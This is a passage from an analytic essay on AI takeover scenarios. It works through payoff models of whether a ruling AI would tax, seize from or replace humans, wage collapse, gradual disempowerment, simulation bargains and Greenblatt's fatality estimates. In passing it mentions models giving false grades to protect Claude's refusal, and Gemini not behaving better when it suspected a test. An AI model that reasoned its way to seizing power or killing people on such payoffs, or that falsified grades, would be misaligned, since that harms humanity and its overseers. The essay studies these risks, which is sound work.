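Finally, one AI rules everywhere. Assadi tells a story about the Mongols, who planned to kill the inhabitants of northern China and turn the country into pasture. An adviser named Yelü Chucai persuaded them to let the Chinese keep working and tax them. Thompson's ruler faces the same decision. It can take a moderate tax T every period, leaving people enough to make it worth their while to produce more. Or it can seize everything now and gain S, after which people produce little and it gets only s in each later period. With a discount factor δ, the two plans are worth:

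Taxing: T + δT + δ²T + … = T / (1 − δ)

Seizing: S + δs + δ²s + … = S + δs / (1 − δ)

Taxing is at least as good when T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives T ≥ S − δS + δs, and rearranging this gives

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

Suppose an AI would gain 100 immediately by seizing (S) and 5 in each later year (s), or 20 every year by taxing (T). It does better by taxing if it values next year's gain at more than 80/95, or about 84%, of the same gain today. At 90%, taxing is worth 200 and seizing 145, so it taxes. At 80%, taxing is worth 100 and seizing 120, so it seizes.

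Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He warns that training AIs to care only about the short term, which some researchers propose as a safety measure, could make a powerful one more destructive. But a long-lived AI could still lose power. If a ruling AI had a 20% chance each year of being displaced by a newer one, it would value next year's gains at no more than 80% of this year's, and in this example it would seize everything while it could.

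Thompson also thinks an AI ruler might limit its own power. A fixed tax rate or a legal process for seizures could encourage people to produce more, and if output rose enough, the AI would gain more than it gave up. People would then benefit from the AI's ability to bind itself, provided it made the commitment to them.

### When machines yield more than taxes

The result depends on people being the best available producers. Thompson assumes that S > T > s, so the ruler always gets less in later years if it ruins people than if it taxes them. That is reasonable for a human king, who can't replace his peasants, but a superintelligence might replace human miners with robots.

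If it did, s would be the robots' output minus their upkeep, which could exceed the tax. In the table, S stays at 100 and T at 20, and only s changes.

| Yearly yield after seizing (s) | Discount factor needed for taxing to be better |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.84 |
| 15 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 1 |
| 40 | 1.33 |

A discount factor is always below 1, so once s reaches 20, an AI gains more from replacing people than from taxing them, however patient it is. With s at 40, for example, an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 would get 2,000 from taxing people and 4,060 from replacing them.

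Patience can even make an AI more dangerous. Suppose building the robots costs 500, so seizing everything loses 400 at first and gains 40 a year afterwards. For an AI with a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted gains would never cover the loss, so it would keep taxing. At 0.97 the robots would be worth about 890 to it, compared with about 670 for the taxes, so the more patient AI would get rid of people. Yelü Chucai's advice was good for the Mongols because Chinese farmers yielded more than pasture would have. If pasture had yielded more, a patient khan would have had less reason to listen.

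Thompson concludes that catastrophe requires three failures at once: people can't punish the AI, they can't flee from it, and it is too impatient to preserve them. The numbers above suggest a fourth failure, which is enough to make patience useless. Thompson answers in a footnote that even an AI better than people at mining zinc might leave the job to them, because its computing power would be worth more on tasks only it could do. This argument from comparative advantage depends on what human work is worth in an economy full of machines. It also has to account for the land, energy and water people use, because the tax they pay would have to exceed what the AI could earn by using those resources another way.

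### Payment in advance

Thompson then considers an AI that has only one chance to take anything and so has no interest in people's future output. This could happen if many AIs had weak claims to the same people. He borrows his answer from the economist Peter Leeson's study of traders and bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People can choose to produce just enough to live on, which leaves little worth stealing. An AI that wants more zinc then has to pay people before they mine it.

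The AI pays in advance if it is patient enough. Suppose the zinc would be worth 50 to it on delivery, and it could instead gain 30 now by ignoring people and doing something else. It should pay if it values a gain at the time of delivery at 60% or more of the same gain now. Once paid, people deliver because the AI could take what little they have if they didn't.

This defence is ingenious, but it protects only things that don't exist yet. An AI that wants the land under the mine, or the sunlight falling on the fields, has no reason to wait for people to produce anything. Thompson also treats humanity as a single player, when millions of separate producers would each be tempted to make a little extra and would together create a stock worth stealing. The defence is weaker still if there are many AIs, because one might steal zinc that another had paid for but not yet received, and then nobody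 would pay in advance. The AIs could prevent this by agreeing to respect one another's purchases, but then they could also agree to divide the mines among themselves.

Thompson's last case is an AI that needs nothing from people and harms them by accident, for example by polluting the air. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that the worse the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. The main difficulty is whether they would have anything to pay with. If cleaner factories would cost the AI 10, people must own something that is worth more than 10 to it and that it can't simply take. People own nothing worth that much to an AI that needs nothing from them, and an AI that nobody can punish can usually take what they own.

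## Would people gain from a more productive AI economy?

AIs that stay peaceful and never take people's property could still leave people poor by doing nearly all the paid work and bidding up the price of land and food. People could also become far richer than anyone is now while owning a tiny part of the economy. The outcome depends mostly on how much human work is worth compared with an AI's, and on what people own when employers stop needing them.

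### Where the extra output would come from

Raising and training a surgeon takes decades, but an AI that could do the same job could be copied onto as many computers as its owner had. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect trillions of AI workers and robots. They call a tenfold rise in output "a very conservative estimate" of what full automation could bring.

Dai gave another reason in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do any job a person can. In many industries bigger companies produce more cheaply, but as a company adds staff, it spends more effort watching them and working around managers who put their own careers first. At some size these costs cancel the savings. Dai argued that if every worker were an AI serving the same boss, nearly all of these costs would disappear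 and companies could grow much larger.

Customers could gain from this too. Suppose one monopoly makes engines for 20 each and another puts them into cars, with no other costs. At a price of P, 100 − P people buy a car. If each company sets its most profitable price, engines sell for 60 and cars for 80, so 20 people buy a car and the companies together earn 1,200. If they merge, the most profitable price for a car is 60, so 40 people buy one and the merged company earns 1,600.

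Dai saw no reason, looking only at output, why copies of one AI shouldn't run the whole economy. He thought some countries might put all their industry under a single AI to outcompete the rest. But workers there would have only one employer, and Assadi's case for secure property depends on there being many AIs that fear one another. The savings from using one AI also depend on its copies working well together, which copies of OpenAI's o3 did not do in the experiment where they withheld information.

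Misaligned AIs might not work hard for their owners. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* compares an AI that owns nothing to a serf, who has little reason to work hard or invent anything. It cites research finding that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's total output by nearly 18%. It proposes property and contract rights for AIs, and argues that people would gain even if AIs took half of everything, once the economy was more than twice as large as it would otherwise have been. If rights raised growth from 3% to 5% a year, people would break even after 36 years. But rights might not raise growth at all, because developers can train an AI to work hard without pay, which landlords could not do with serfs.

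### How fast could the economy grow?

The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect growth to speed up gradually. In their model every task is essential, so the tasks that improve slowest hold back the rest. Software is about 2% of American output, and if AI did all of that work infinitely well, total output would rise by about 2% or less. If AI became infinitely good at all the mental work that now earns a third of national income, output would rise by less than 20%. Both calculations hold everything else fixed, but over time automated research also produces better machines, which take over more tasks.

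One simulation of AI's effect on economic growth used two assumptions about how quickly machines improve. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Actual income can't become infinite, so this result only shows that the model doesn't limit growth once machines can do everything.

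Other forecasts vary widely. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts Jones's fastest scenario at 13% by 2040, but forecasts at least 30% by then because it expects automation to come sooner. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects estimates that run from an extra 0.12% a year to 30% a year or more. It also quotes Yudkowsky, who mainly expects growth to stay at 5% until everyone suddenly dies. On his view, healthy growth would not be evidence of safety. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks weak links could even make the harm come sooner, because breaking one essential link, such as the financial system, can be very damaging.

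Explosive growth and high wages may not go together for long. As long as some essential tasks need people, those tasks limit output, and the people who do them can earn high wages. Output grows explosively once machines can do all of these tasks, but employers then no longer need people to do them.

### What trade guarantees

Many economists reply that people will always have something to sell, because of comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in whatever it can make by giving up the least of other goods, even if a rival is better at making everything. Suppose an AI and a person can each make widgets or designs:

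| | Widgets in an hour | Designs in an hour | What one design costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 | 100 | 10 widgets |
| Person | 1 | 0.01 | 100 widgets |

Suppose a person can make a widget in an hour or a design in 100 hours, and an AI is a thousand times faster at widgets and ten thousand times faster at designs. Both gain if the person sells widgets and the AI sells designs, because the AI gives up only 10 widgets to make a design, while the person gives up 100. If a design sells for 20 widgets, the person gets one for 20 hours of work instead of 100. The AI receives 20 widgets for 36 seconds of work, in which it could have made only 10.

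The person still makes only one widget an hour, while the AI makes one in 3.6 seconds. If an hour of the AI's time costs $1, nobody will pay the person more than a tenth of a cent for an hour's work.

The person also needs food, which takes land and energy to produce. Suppose the land and energy that keep the person alive for an hour would let an AI make 5 widgets. Using them to support the worker yields 1 widget instead of 5, so employing the person is no longer profitable. The theorem of comparative advantage assumes that both producers exist and covers only how they should divide their time. It guarantees that both gain from trade, but not that either earns enough to live on.

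Someone who owns the land is safe in this example, because they can live off it or rent it out for up to 5 widgets an hour. Someone with only their labour to sell earns 1 widget an hour and needs 5. Comparative advantage can therefore do what Salib, Goldstein and Thompson hope only if people produce more than an AI could with the resources that support them.

### Trading with ants

Pessimists often say that an AI wouldn't trade with us, just as we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), an AI researcher, thinks they are wrong about why we don't. She argues that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as clearing pipes or sweeping floors, but that we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay. She estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, and that a colony could clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria for around $5 a day. Human cleaners charge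 about $35 an hour.

AIs and people can talk to each other, so this obstacle doesn't apply to them. Even a very simple bargain could be worth making. If we could tell the ants in a kitchen that they would get a plate of honey outside for leaving, we would save ourselves the trouble of killing them.

Grace concedes that people could eventually be less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to us, because ants can do things people can't, whereas AIs may come to do everything people do. A human worker also needs far more land and energy than an ant, and an AI could put those to other uses. Her argument is a good reason to expect trade while people still have useful skills, but it doesn't show how long they will have them.

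### Could wages fall below the cost of living?

Barnett, who is an optimist about most of this, thinks wages probably will fall below what people need to survive. His argument in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) starts from a standard formula for output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour and K is capital such as factories and roads. The exponents a and b lie between 0 and 1, and they add up to less than 1 if production also needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds:

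wage = a × A × L^(a − 1) × K^b

Since a − 1 is negative, more labour on its own lowers wages, and an AI that can replace a person in any job adds to labour. Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3, and AIs multiply labour by 100 while capital grows tenfold. If A stays the same, output rises about 32-fold but wages fall by about two-thirds. Wages would rise only if better technology more than tripled A. If capital also grows a hundredfold, output rises about 63-fold, but wages still fall by more than a third without better technology, because the amount of land is fixed.

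Better technology could outpace this for many years, as it has since the Industrial Revolution, and Barnett thinks wages might well rise at first. He doubts it can do so forever. Productivity growth of only 1% a year would multiply output per worker by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

In earlier centuries, when wages fell too low, workers starved, and the shortage of labour pushed wages up again. AIs would prevent that recovery, because they could replace all the missing workers. Wages could then fall to the cost of running an AI, which may be much less than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett guesses that there is a one in three chance of this happening by 2045 and a two in three chance by 2125. Laws protecting human jobs, or customers who prefer human workers, could delay it.

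The Yale economist Restrepo (2025) is more hopeful about wages in *We Won't be Missed*. In his model, AIs eventually take part in all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy, but may leave some hospitality or live performance to people. A person's labour is worth at most the computing power needed to replace it. This limit is never zero because computing power always has other uses.

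Restrepo also proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If they earned less, moving a few of them to a zone without AI, where they could produce what people produce today, would raise total output. But an efficient market would already have made every move that raises output, so they can't earn less.

The proof works only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. People in the zone also need land and energy, and would have to outbid the AIs for them. Restrepo accepts this but expects AIs to expand the supply of both. He and Barnett disagree mainly about how long AIs can keep land and energy plentiful. Barnett's forecast is more believable for the very long run, because the Earth's land is limited, but it is not much help in predicting the next few decades.

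Even if wages rose for a while, people might not gain in the long run. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sketches a future, inspired by economists' simulations, in which wages grow while machines take over most tasks, then collapse before machines have taken over all of them.

Even if Restrepo is right about wages, workers' share of total income would fall toward zero. In his model, it can't exceed human brains' share of the world's computing capacity. If computers had a thousand times the capacity of all human brains, workers would get less than 0.1% of income. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* also predicts that the share will approach zero, or stay higher only because of a few top earners such as entertainers. People may always pay to watch other people perform, but that would mostly move money between humans unless AIs also came to value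 human performances.

### Living off capital

People can live on income other than wages. If output rises a thousandfold and humans keep 1% of it, their total income is ten times today's. In general, humans' total income rises if their share of output is larger than one divided by the factor by which output grows.

The economist Alex Tabarrok applies similar arithmetic to the next ten years in Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026). He assumes that without AI, output per person would grow 2% a year and workers would get 60% of it. If AI raises growth to 5%, workers' share can fall to about 45% without leaving them worse off, and at 10% growth it can fall to 28%. In his most extreme scenario, workers get 22.9%, and a transfer of 5.3% of output would make up the difference.

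Tabarrok's calculations cover workers as a whole, and he points out that some could lose heavily. The calculations also assume that governments can tax whoever receives the rest, which is harder if some AIs own themselves. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, note that inequality within a country is the same whether foreigners or autonomous AIs take the gains. A government can tax a foreign factory because it controls the land the factory stands on. To tax a powerful AI, it would need either the same kind of control or the AI's consent.

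The gains would also go mainly to people who are already rich. Growiec and colleagues put the American Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything, at 0.42 for income before taxes and benefits, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. They think the most effective remedies would be giving everyone a stake in the machines or taxing the machines to pay everyone an income.

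Barnett and colleagues are less worried, because they think even a small amount of capital will probably pay for a comfortable retirement. Whether it does depends on how much the economy grows. If $10,000 in shares grew tenfold along with output, it would become $100,000, which would pay $5,000 a year at a 5% return. If it grew a hundredfold, it would pay $50,000 a year.

Barnett and colleagues argue that the state could support people who own little or nothing. If American tax revenue rose tenfold, they say, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult over $150,000 a year. They compare future humans to the citizens of Qatar, who make up about 6% of the workforce and receive generous benefits, while migrants do most of the work. The comparison depends on AIs staying in the position of the migrants, who can't vote and have little power over the state. It is less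 relevant to a society in which the workers are more powerful than the citizens and own most of the property.

People's wealth could grow rapidly even as their share of total wealth shrank to almost nothing. Suppose people and AIs each start with half of all wealth, and AIs' wealth grows 30% a year while people's grows 20% because people spend more of their income. After 57 years, people would own about 1% of all wealth but be more than 30,000 times richer than at the start.

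Having a small share of total income matters most for buying or renting things in fixed supply, such as land. If rents rose a thousandfold along with output, people with ten times today's income could afford to rent only a hundredth as much land. They would depend on land they still owned, or on growing food with much less land. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this could leave people struggling to afford necessities even in an economy producing more than ever.

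Keeping even 1% may be difficult. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) cites the industrialists who overtook landowners despite starting with much less. Factories earned higher returns than land and were easier to expand. New kinds of capital, such as AI systems, could overtake today's shares and houses in the same way. Owning shares in a broad range of companies gives some protection, but only if the companies that own the new capital sell shares to the public.

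### Institutions that no longer need people

Barnett accepts that people's share of wealth and influence will shrink, and would welcome a peaceful handover. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025), he says he wouldn't call a handover peaceful if AIs made the atmosphere too hot for people to survive, or subverted the law until people had no rights.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a comfortable minority without influence would stay comfortable. They argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, so it has reason to educate its citizens and to avoid provoking them too far. Companies need staff, and customers with wages to spend. Kulveit and colleagues think we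 underestimate how much we benefit from being needed, because we have never lived without it.

Governments' dependence on their citizens protects people, and AIs could end that dependence without planning to. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a country with a human army fears one with automated weapons. This could happen even if every AI follows its instructions exactly. Once AIs pay most of the taxes, staff the offices and police the streets, a government loses little by ignoring its citizens, and it no longer has to worry that its soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. If the AIs have goals of their own, they can use their wealth to speed up this change, much as the tobacco industry used its money to influence laws and public opinion.

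Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AIs to pay everyone an income would solve the economic problem but make people depend on the state just as the state stops depending on them. People who once funded the government through taxes would live on its payments, which it could threaten to stop.

Their main evidence is the rentier state, a country whose government is funded by oil or other resource income and needs little from its citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) goes further and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is false for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens are comfortable but have little say in government. Qatar, which Barnett and colleagues present as a model, is another such state. Together, these countries are better evidence that people would lose influence than that they would go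 hungry.

Norway earns a lot from oil and is still one of the world's most secure democracies. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it still needs its citizens to work. Its example supports the paper's advice to tax AI early, while governments still have reason to care what voters think.

Barnett and colleagues point out that over the past century, rich countries have raised social spending from single-digit percentages of output to between 15% and 35%, mostly for people who work little, such as the old and the disabled. They argue that wealthy people would have stopped this if they could. This is decent evidence that voters can secure an income without being economically useful, but it all comes from a time when most voters were also workers and governments depended on their taxes.

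When Kulveit posted the paper on a forum, Barnett replied that groups often lose relative power as economies grow. The aristocracy declined with the Industrial Revolution, and people don't generally regard that as bad. But aristocrats' children could become lawyers or manufacturers, while people who could do nothing better than an AI would have no new profession to enter.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply on another forum, rates such scenarios about ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. It also argues that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI is aligned, since people are often selfish and incompetent. That argument doesn't apply to misaligned AI, but its suggestion that people could deal with problems as they emerge is more relevant here. People would easily notice falling wages while they still had votes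 and some wealth. They would have to act before employers and governments could manage without them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from the change to spend heavily to stop them.

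## Would an AI spare people at a small cost?

If people could no longer resist a ruling AI, and the land and energy they used were worth more to it than anything they produced, it would gain nothing by keeping them alive. But it would also lose very little by doing so, and some writers think that even a faint concern for people would then be enough to save them.

The usual example is sunlight. Imagine that the AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson sphere. Earth has a radius of about 6.4 million metres and is about 150 billion metres from the Sun, so the share of the Sun's light that reaches it is

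π × (6.4 million)² / (4π × (150 billion)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion. The AI could leave a gap in the collectors for that light. The gap would have to move with Earth. A fixed one would have to form a ring along the whole of Earth's orbit, which would cost about one part in 23,000.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky answered people who say that AIs will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He compared this to expecting Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, to give someone $77. Arnault can easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to send the money. If he wanted to pay, his wealth would hardly matter. Similarly, an AI that wanted to keep people alive wouldn't need a large solar system, because a human body runs on about 100 watts. Eight billion people use 800 gigawatts, or roughly one part in 200,000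 of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

This refutes the claim that an AI would spare people just because doing so would take few of its resources. It provides little evidence about how likely an AI is to care slightly about people. Billionaires are a rather hopeful example on that question, since many of them give strangers far more than one part in two billion of their money.

An AI that was content with a few gigawatts would not need to take all the sunlight. Yudkowsky thinks its makers would consider it a failure and build a more ambitious one. He adds that a lazy AI might build an ambitious AI to do its work. An AI with a hundred different wants would take all the light if more light always helped satisfy at least one of them.

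### Soares and Christiano

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares made the basic case that an AI that doesn't care about people at all would kill them. It could harvest energy from both the Sun and life on Earth, and it would burn forests, animals and people for fuel if that yielded more energy than it took to collect them. Anything it left alone would freeze once its collectors blocked the Sun. It would also have a reason to get rid of people who had just built one superintelligence, because they might build another.

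Christiano replied in the comments that Soares should have used numbers. He guessed that killing everyone would add between a trillionth and a billionth to an AI's resources. Soares had recalled, without much confidence, that burning the living things on a square metre releases about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. If so, burning all life on Earth would give the AI a one-time gain of about ten days of Earth's sunlight. Christiano thought the AI would lose more from slower industrial growth, because sparing people would require it to keep Earth habitable. He put the delay at around a month.

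With so little at stake, even a tiny preference for or against people would outweigh the resources. A trillionth of the world's yearly output is about $100. Christiano pointed out that people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Another commenter responded to the worry about a rival superintelligence by arguing that several AI guards for every human would use little energy compared with what it takes to keep the human alive.

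Soares limited his argument to a completely indifferent AI and agreed that an AI might well care a tiny bit about something resembling humans. But he thinks making an AI care even slightly about actual people is almost as hard as aligning it fully.

### Would training leave some kindness?

Christiano's main evidence is that humans, the one intelligent species we know, are slightly kind to the weak. He guesses that people would give well over a millionth of their resources to protect what weaker creatures want, if those creatures weren't in the way. Anyone confident that an AI would give less than a trillionth has to explain why it would be a million times less kind than people.

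Humans evolved to be kind without anyone designing them to be, so kindness doesn't seem to need a careful designer. AIs also learn by imitating human writing, and developers reward them for treating people well. A mind with more separate desires is more likely to have at least one that is kind. Christiano could accept an estimate of 50% for the chance that an AI would care a little about people, but he thinks 10% is too low.

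Yudkowsky answers that human kindness came from a series of accidents. Our ancestors lived in small groups and traded favours, they weren't clever enough to keep exact track of relatives and debts, and they understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. AIs have a different history. Christiano thinks this list supports his side, because if many unrelated accidents each made humans a little kinder, other minds have probably had accidents of their own.

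He took one objection more seriously. Evolution shaped people mostly before they were very clever, but developers keep training an AI after it becomes clever, which could remove any kindness that reduced its reward. This would happen only if kindness were a disadvantage in training, as it might be in jobs such as running a ruthless business.

The models that gave false grades to protect Claude's refusal to help with mass surveillance provide some support for Christiano's view, because they had picked up something like human moral concern from their training. Nobody knows whether that concern would last in a system that could rethink its own goals.

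### Caring in the wrong way

In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* (2025), another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an AI that cared slightly about people might not do what they want. People who love nature might still rid it of parasites that eat their hosts alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve people might likewise want to change them.

Yudkowsky and Soares give examples of what could happen if an AI devoted a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. They expect the actual outcome to be much stranger, if an AI cares at all.

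Christiano replied to an earlier version of this argument that someone trying to help a weaker species would notice if it hated the help, then try something else or leave it alone. Helping people in the best possible way may be very hard, but not murdering them is much easier. This partly persuaded Soares, who came to think it more likely that an AI would keep people and change them to suit itself instead of killing them. Christiano's reply works for an AI that cares about what people say they want, but an AI that is interested in people the way a collector is interested in butterflies might ignore what they say.

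An AI that cares slightly about people may still use none of its resources to help them. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argues that small concern would often be enough. A forum commenter on his *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents doesn't spend 1% of their fruit budget on apples, but buys only peaches. If saving Earth would leave an AI with one fewer galaxy in the long run, it may likewise prefer the galaxy every time, even if that is only a billionth of what it can reach.

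Whether a misaligned AI would spare people depends partly on how it values extra resources. Suppose one AI values each galaxy at 1 and human survival at 0.01. If saving people requires giving up one galaxy, it lets them die, however many galaxies it has. Suppose another AI values its resources by their logarithm, so that each doubling is worth the same. Giving up a billionth of its resources lowers their value to it by about a billionth of a unit, so it saves people if it values their survival more than that. The paperclip maximiser values resources like the first AI, and most people value them more like the second.

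Greenblatt replied that he wasn't assuming an AI would value extra resources less and less as it gained more. He meant an AI that would give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources to keep people alive, even if it became extremely rich. Even people who try to maximize total benefit probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The commenter thought this restraint was a human habit that training by reward was unlikely to produce.

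### Is the AI being tested?

An AI with no kindness might spare people because it couldn't be sure that it wasn't in a simulation. Matolcsi develops this old idea in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). Suppose some civilisations succeed in aligning their AIs and come to control many planets. They could run convincing simulations of worlds like ours in which a misaligned AI has just taken over. If the simulated AI commits to leaving Earth's people alone, they give it ten real planets. If it harms people, or investigates whether it is in a simulation before committing, it gets at best a computer to run on.

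A paperclip maximiser that has just taken over would then have to consider whether it was in one of these simulations. If its world is real, sparing Earth costs it one planet, and if not, sparing Earth earns it ten. If p is the chance that it is in such a simulation, it should spare people when

10 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

which is true whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. It could still take the rest of the universe afterwards.

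Soares doubts that successful civilisations would have enough resources to compensate AIs for sparing people in all the failed ones. If humanity now needed the equivalent of 75 lucky coin tosses to succeed, it would succeed about once in 4 × 10²² attempts. Matolcsi thinks the odds are far better, and that we should also count civilisations whose histories split from ours perhaps 200 years ago. Soares also expects successful civilisations to use their planets for something more enjoyable. Matolcsi answers that a few people who felt strongly about it could provide the planets, and promises to be one of them.

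The AI also has to guess what its simulators want, since some might reward it for something other than sparing people, such as freezing them and keeping them as specimens. Matolcsi's plan also assumes that the AI reasons carefully about such things before it acts. Today's models don't always do so, and when Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected that the consent experiment was a test, it behaved no better than when it had no such suspicion.

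An AI might also keep people to sell them. If it expected to meet aliens, some of them might pay for living humans, or for scans of human brains. Soares finds the sale of scans plausible, but thinks most people would call it death if an AI destroyed their bodies and aliens revived the copies a billion years later. Greenblatt guesses that preserving people only as computer programs would take something like a trillionth of an AI's resources, while preserving Earth might take up to a billionth. An AI that saved people only to trade them would therefore have some reason to keep them as scans, which take fewer resources.

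### Reasons to kill anyway

A month's delay is a tiny loss only for an extremely patient AI. If an AI values a gain next year at 90% of the same gain now, it loses almost 1% of the total value of its plans by putting them all off for a month, about nine million times as much as a billionth. Greenblatt points out that an impatient AI would also have less to gain from taking over and would be more willing to accept a deal. But if it did take over, it would spare people only if it cared about them much more than a patient AI would need to.

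Competition could make even a patient AI hurry. Christiano thought in 2023 that the most likely cause of human deaths would be powerful AIs fighting one another. A society of AIs would lose almost nothing by taking a few extra days to spare people, but an AI that got a few days ahead of its rivals could end up with a far larger share of resources. Good coordination among AIs would help people, because AIs that had already settled who gets what could wait without losing their share.

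An AI only somewhat stronger than humanity might kill people to win. It would face missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and a deadly virus could remove most of these dangers at once. One commenter thought it might start a nuclear war, since radiation and hunger hurt people more than machines. Greenblatt expects that such a war would kill fewer than a quarter of all people. He adds that human coups usually kill few people, and that if an AI were gathering power slowly, killing people might only provoke resistance.

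Critics replied that coup leaders need a population to rule, whereas an AI with enough robots wouldn't. This weakens the comparison with coups, but not the point about provoking resistance. An AI would have the strongest reason for mass killing if it already had robots to replace human workers but could still lose to human armies.

A small concern for people would do little to prevent these deaths, because an AI that lost a war would lose far more than a billionth of its resources. An AI could also be too disorganised to act on a tiny concern. Greenblatt notes that people and companies hardly ever do things they care about only very slightly, even when doing them would take almost no resources.

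### How many people would die?

Greenblatt combined these considerations in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He assumed that misaligned AIs had seized practically all power, and that they had not gained it through deals with people that they mostly kept. He guessed that, on average, about half of the people alive at the time would die, and that the chance of extinction was about 25%.

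He started with industrial growth, which could kill everyone by boiling the oceans or using up the materials that living things depend on. He thought it 85% likely that AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, whether from kindness or for trade. He gave a 20% chance that this motive would fail to save people, for instance because the AIs were impatient or racing one another. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives 68%, which he rounded to a 70% chance that people survive industrial growth. He then raised this estimate slightly because some AIs might care a lot about people and others might not want to grow quickly.

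| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | a further 10% chance that a large share of people die |
| AIs that want to kill or drastically alter people | 4% | a further 4% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industrial growth doesn't cause extinction | 5% | about 25% of people die on average |

The chances of extinction add up to roughly a quarter. In the other three-quarters of cases, Greenblatt expected about 35% of people to die, which adds another 26% of everyone alive to the expected death toll.

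He called these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and the result depends heavily on the 85% figure. One reader put that figure at no more than 10 to 15%. At 15%, a slight motive to spare people would save them from industrial growth in only about 12% of cases, and most people would probably die in the rest.

Greenblatt later became more pessimistic, putting the chance that industrial growth would kill more than half of all people at about 35%. He then thought AIs were only 35% likely to be kind enough to devote even a ten-billionth of their resources to people. About 60% of his hope came from trade, including bargains like Matolcsi's between parties that never meet. The hope of survival therefore rests mostly on trade, its most speculative part. Kindness and trade could also fail together, because trade would require aliens to care about people too.

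Even if half of people die on average, that may not be the likely outcome. Another reader expected either few people or nearly everyone to die. He thought people would resist an AI that was boiling the oceans, and the AI would then either lose or decide to kill the rest. He compared this with fatal airliner crashes, about half of which kill everyone on board. He expected about 89% of people to die in a takeover.

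Greenblatt doesn't think the exact chance of people being killed should change what anyone does about AI, because people would lose control of the future either way. One of Soares's critics thought it matters more. Most people care far more about whether their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, and the critic argued that telling them everyone will almost certainly die would mislead them if the chance were closer to half.

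## Would a future run by misaligned AIs be good without people?

Earth is a tiny part of what a superintelligence could reach. Even if everyone here died, AIs might settle billions of other stars, and some writers think what the AIs did there could be good. People could accept or reject this value claim whether they expect AIs to kill everyone or to trade peacefully.

In 2018 Christiano asked which AIs people should be willing to put in charge of the universe, even if those AIs had goals of their own. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor's future must be worth at least 90% as much as an aligned one. He guessed that misaligned AIs flourishing in their own way would recover about 25% of the value that people lose by failing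 at alignment. By that estimate, an average misaligned AI would fall far short, although he thought more reflection could move his guess down to zero or above 90%.

Extinction may not deserve a score of 0 because, as one commenter pointed out, aliens with good lives might settle the stars if humans died out. An AI that took those stars and made nothing of value would then be much worse than a nuclear war that killed everyone on Earth.

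### Children or companies

Many people feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do, as parents are for their children. Christiano thought it was just as reasonable to compare AIs to a company, since developers build them to do useful work. In that case, the universe might end up run by an automated PepsiCo pursuing some strange machine version of profit. That might be valuable in itself, but hardly anyone would assume so. He thought neither comparison was accurate enough to settle the question.

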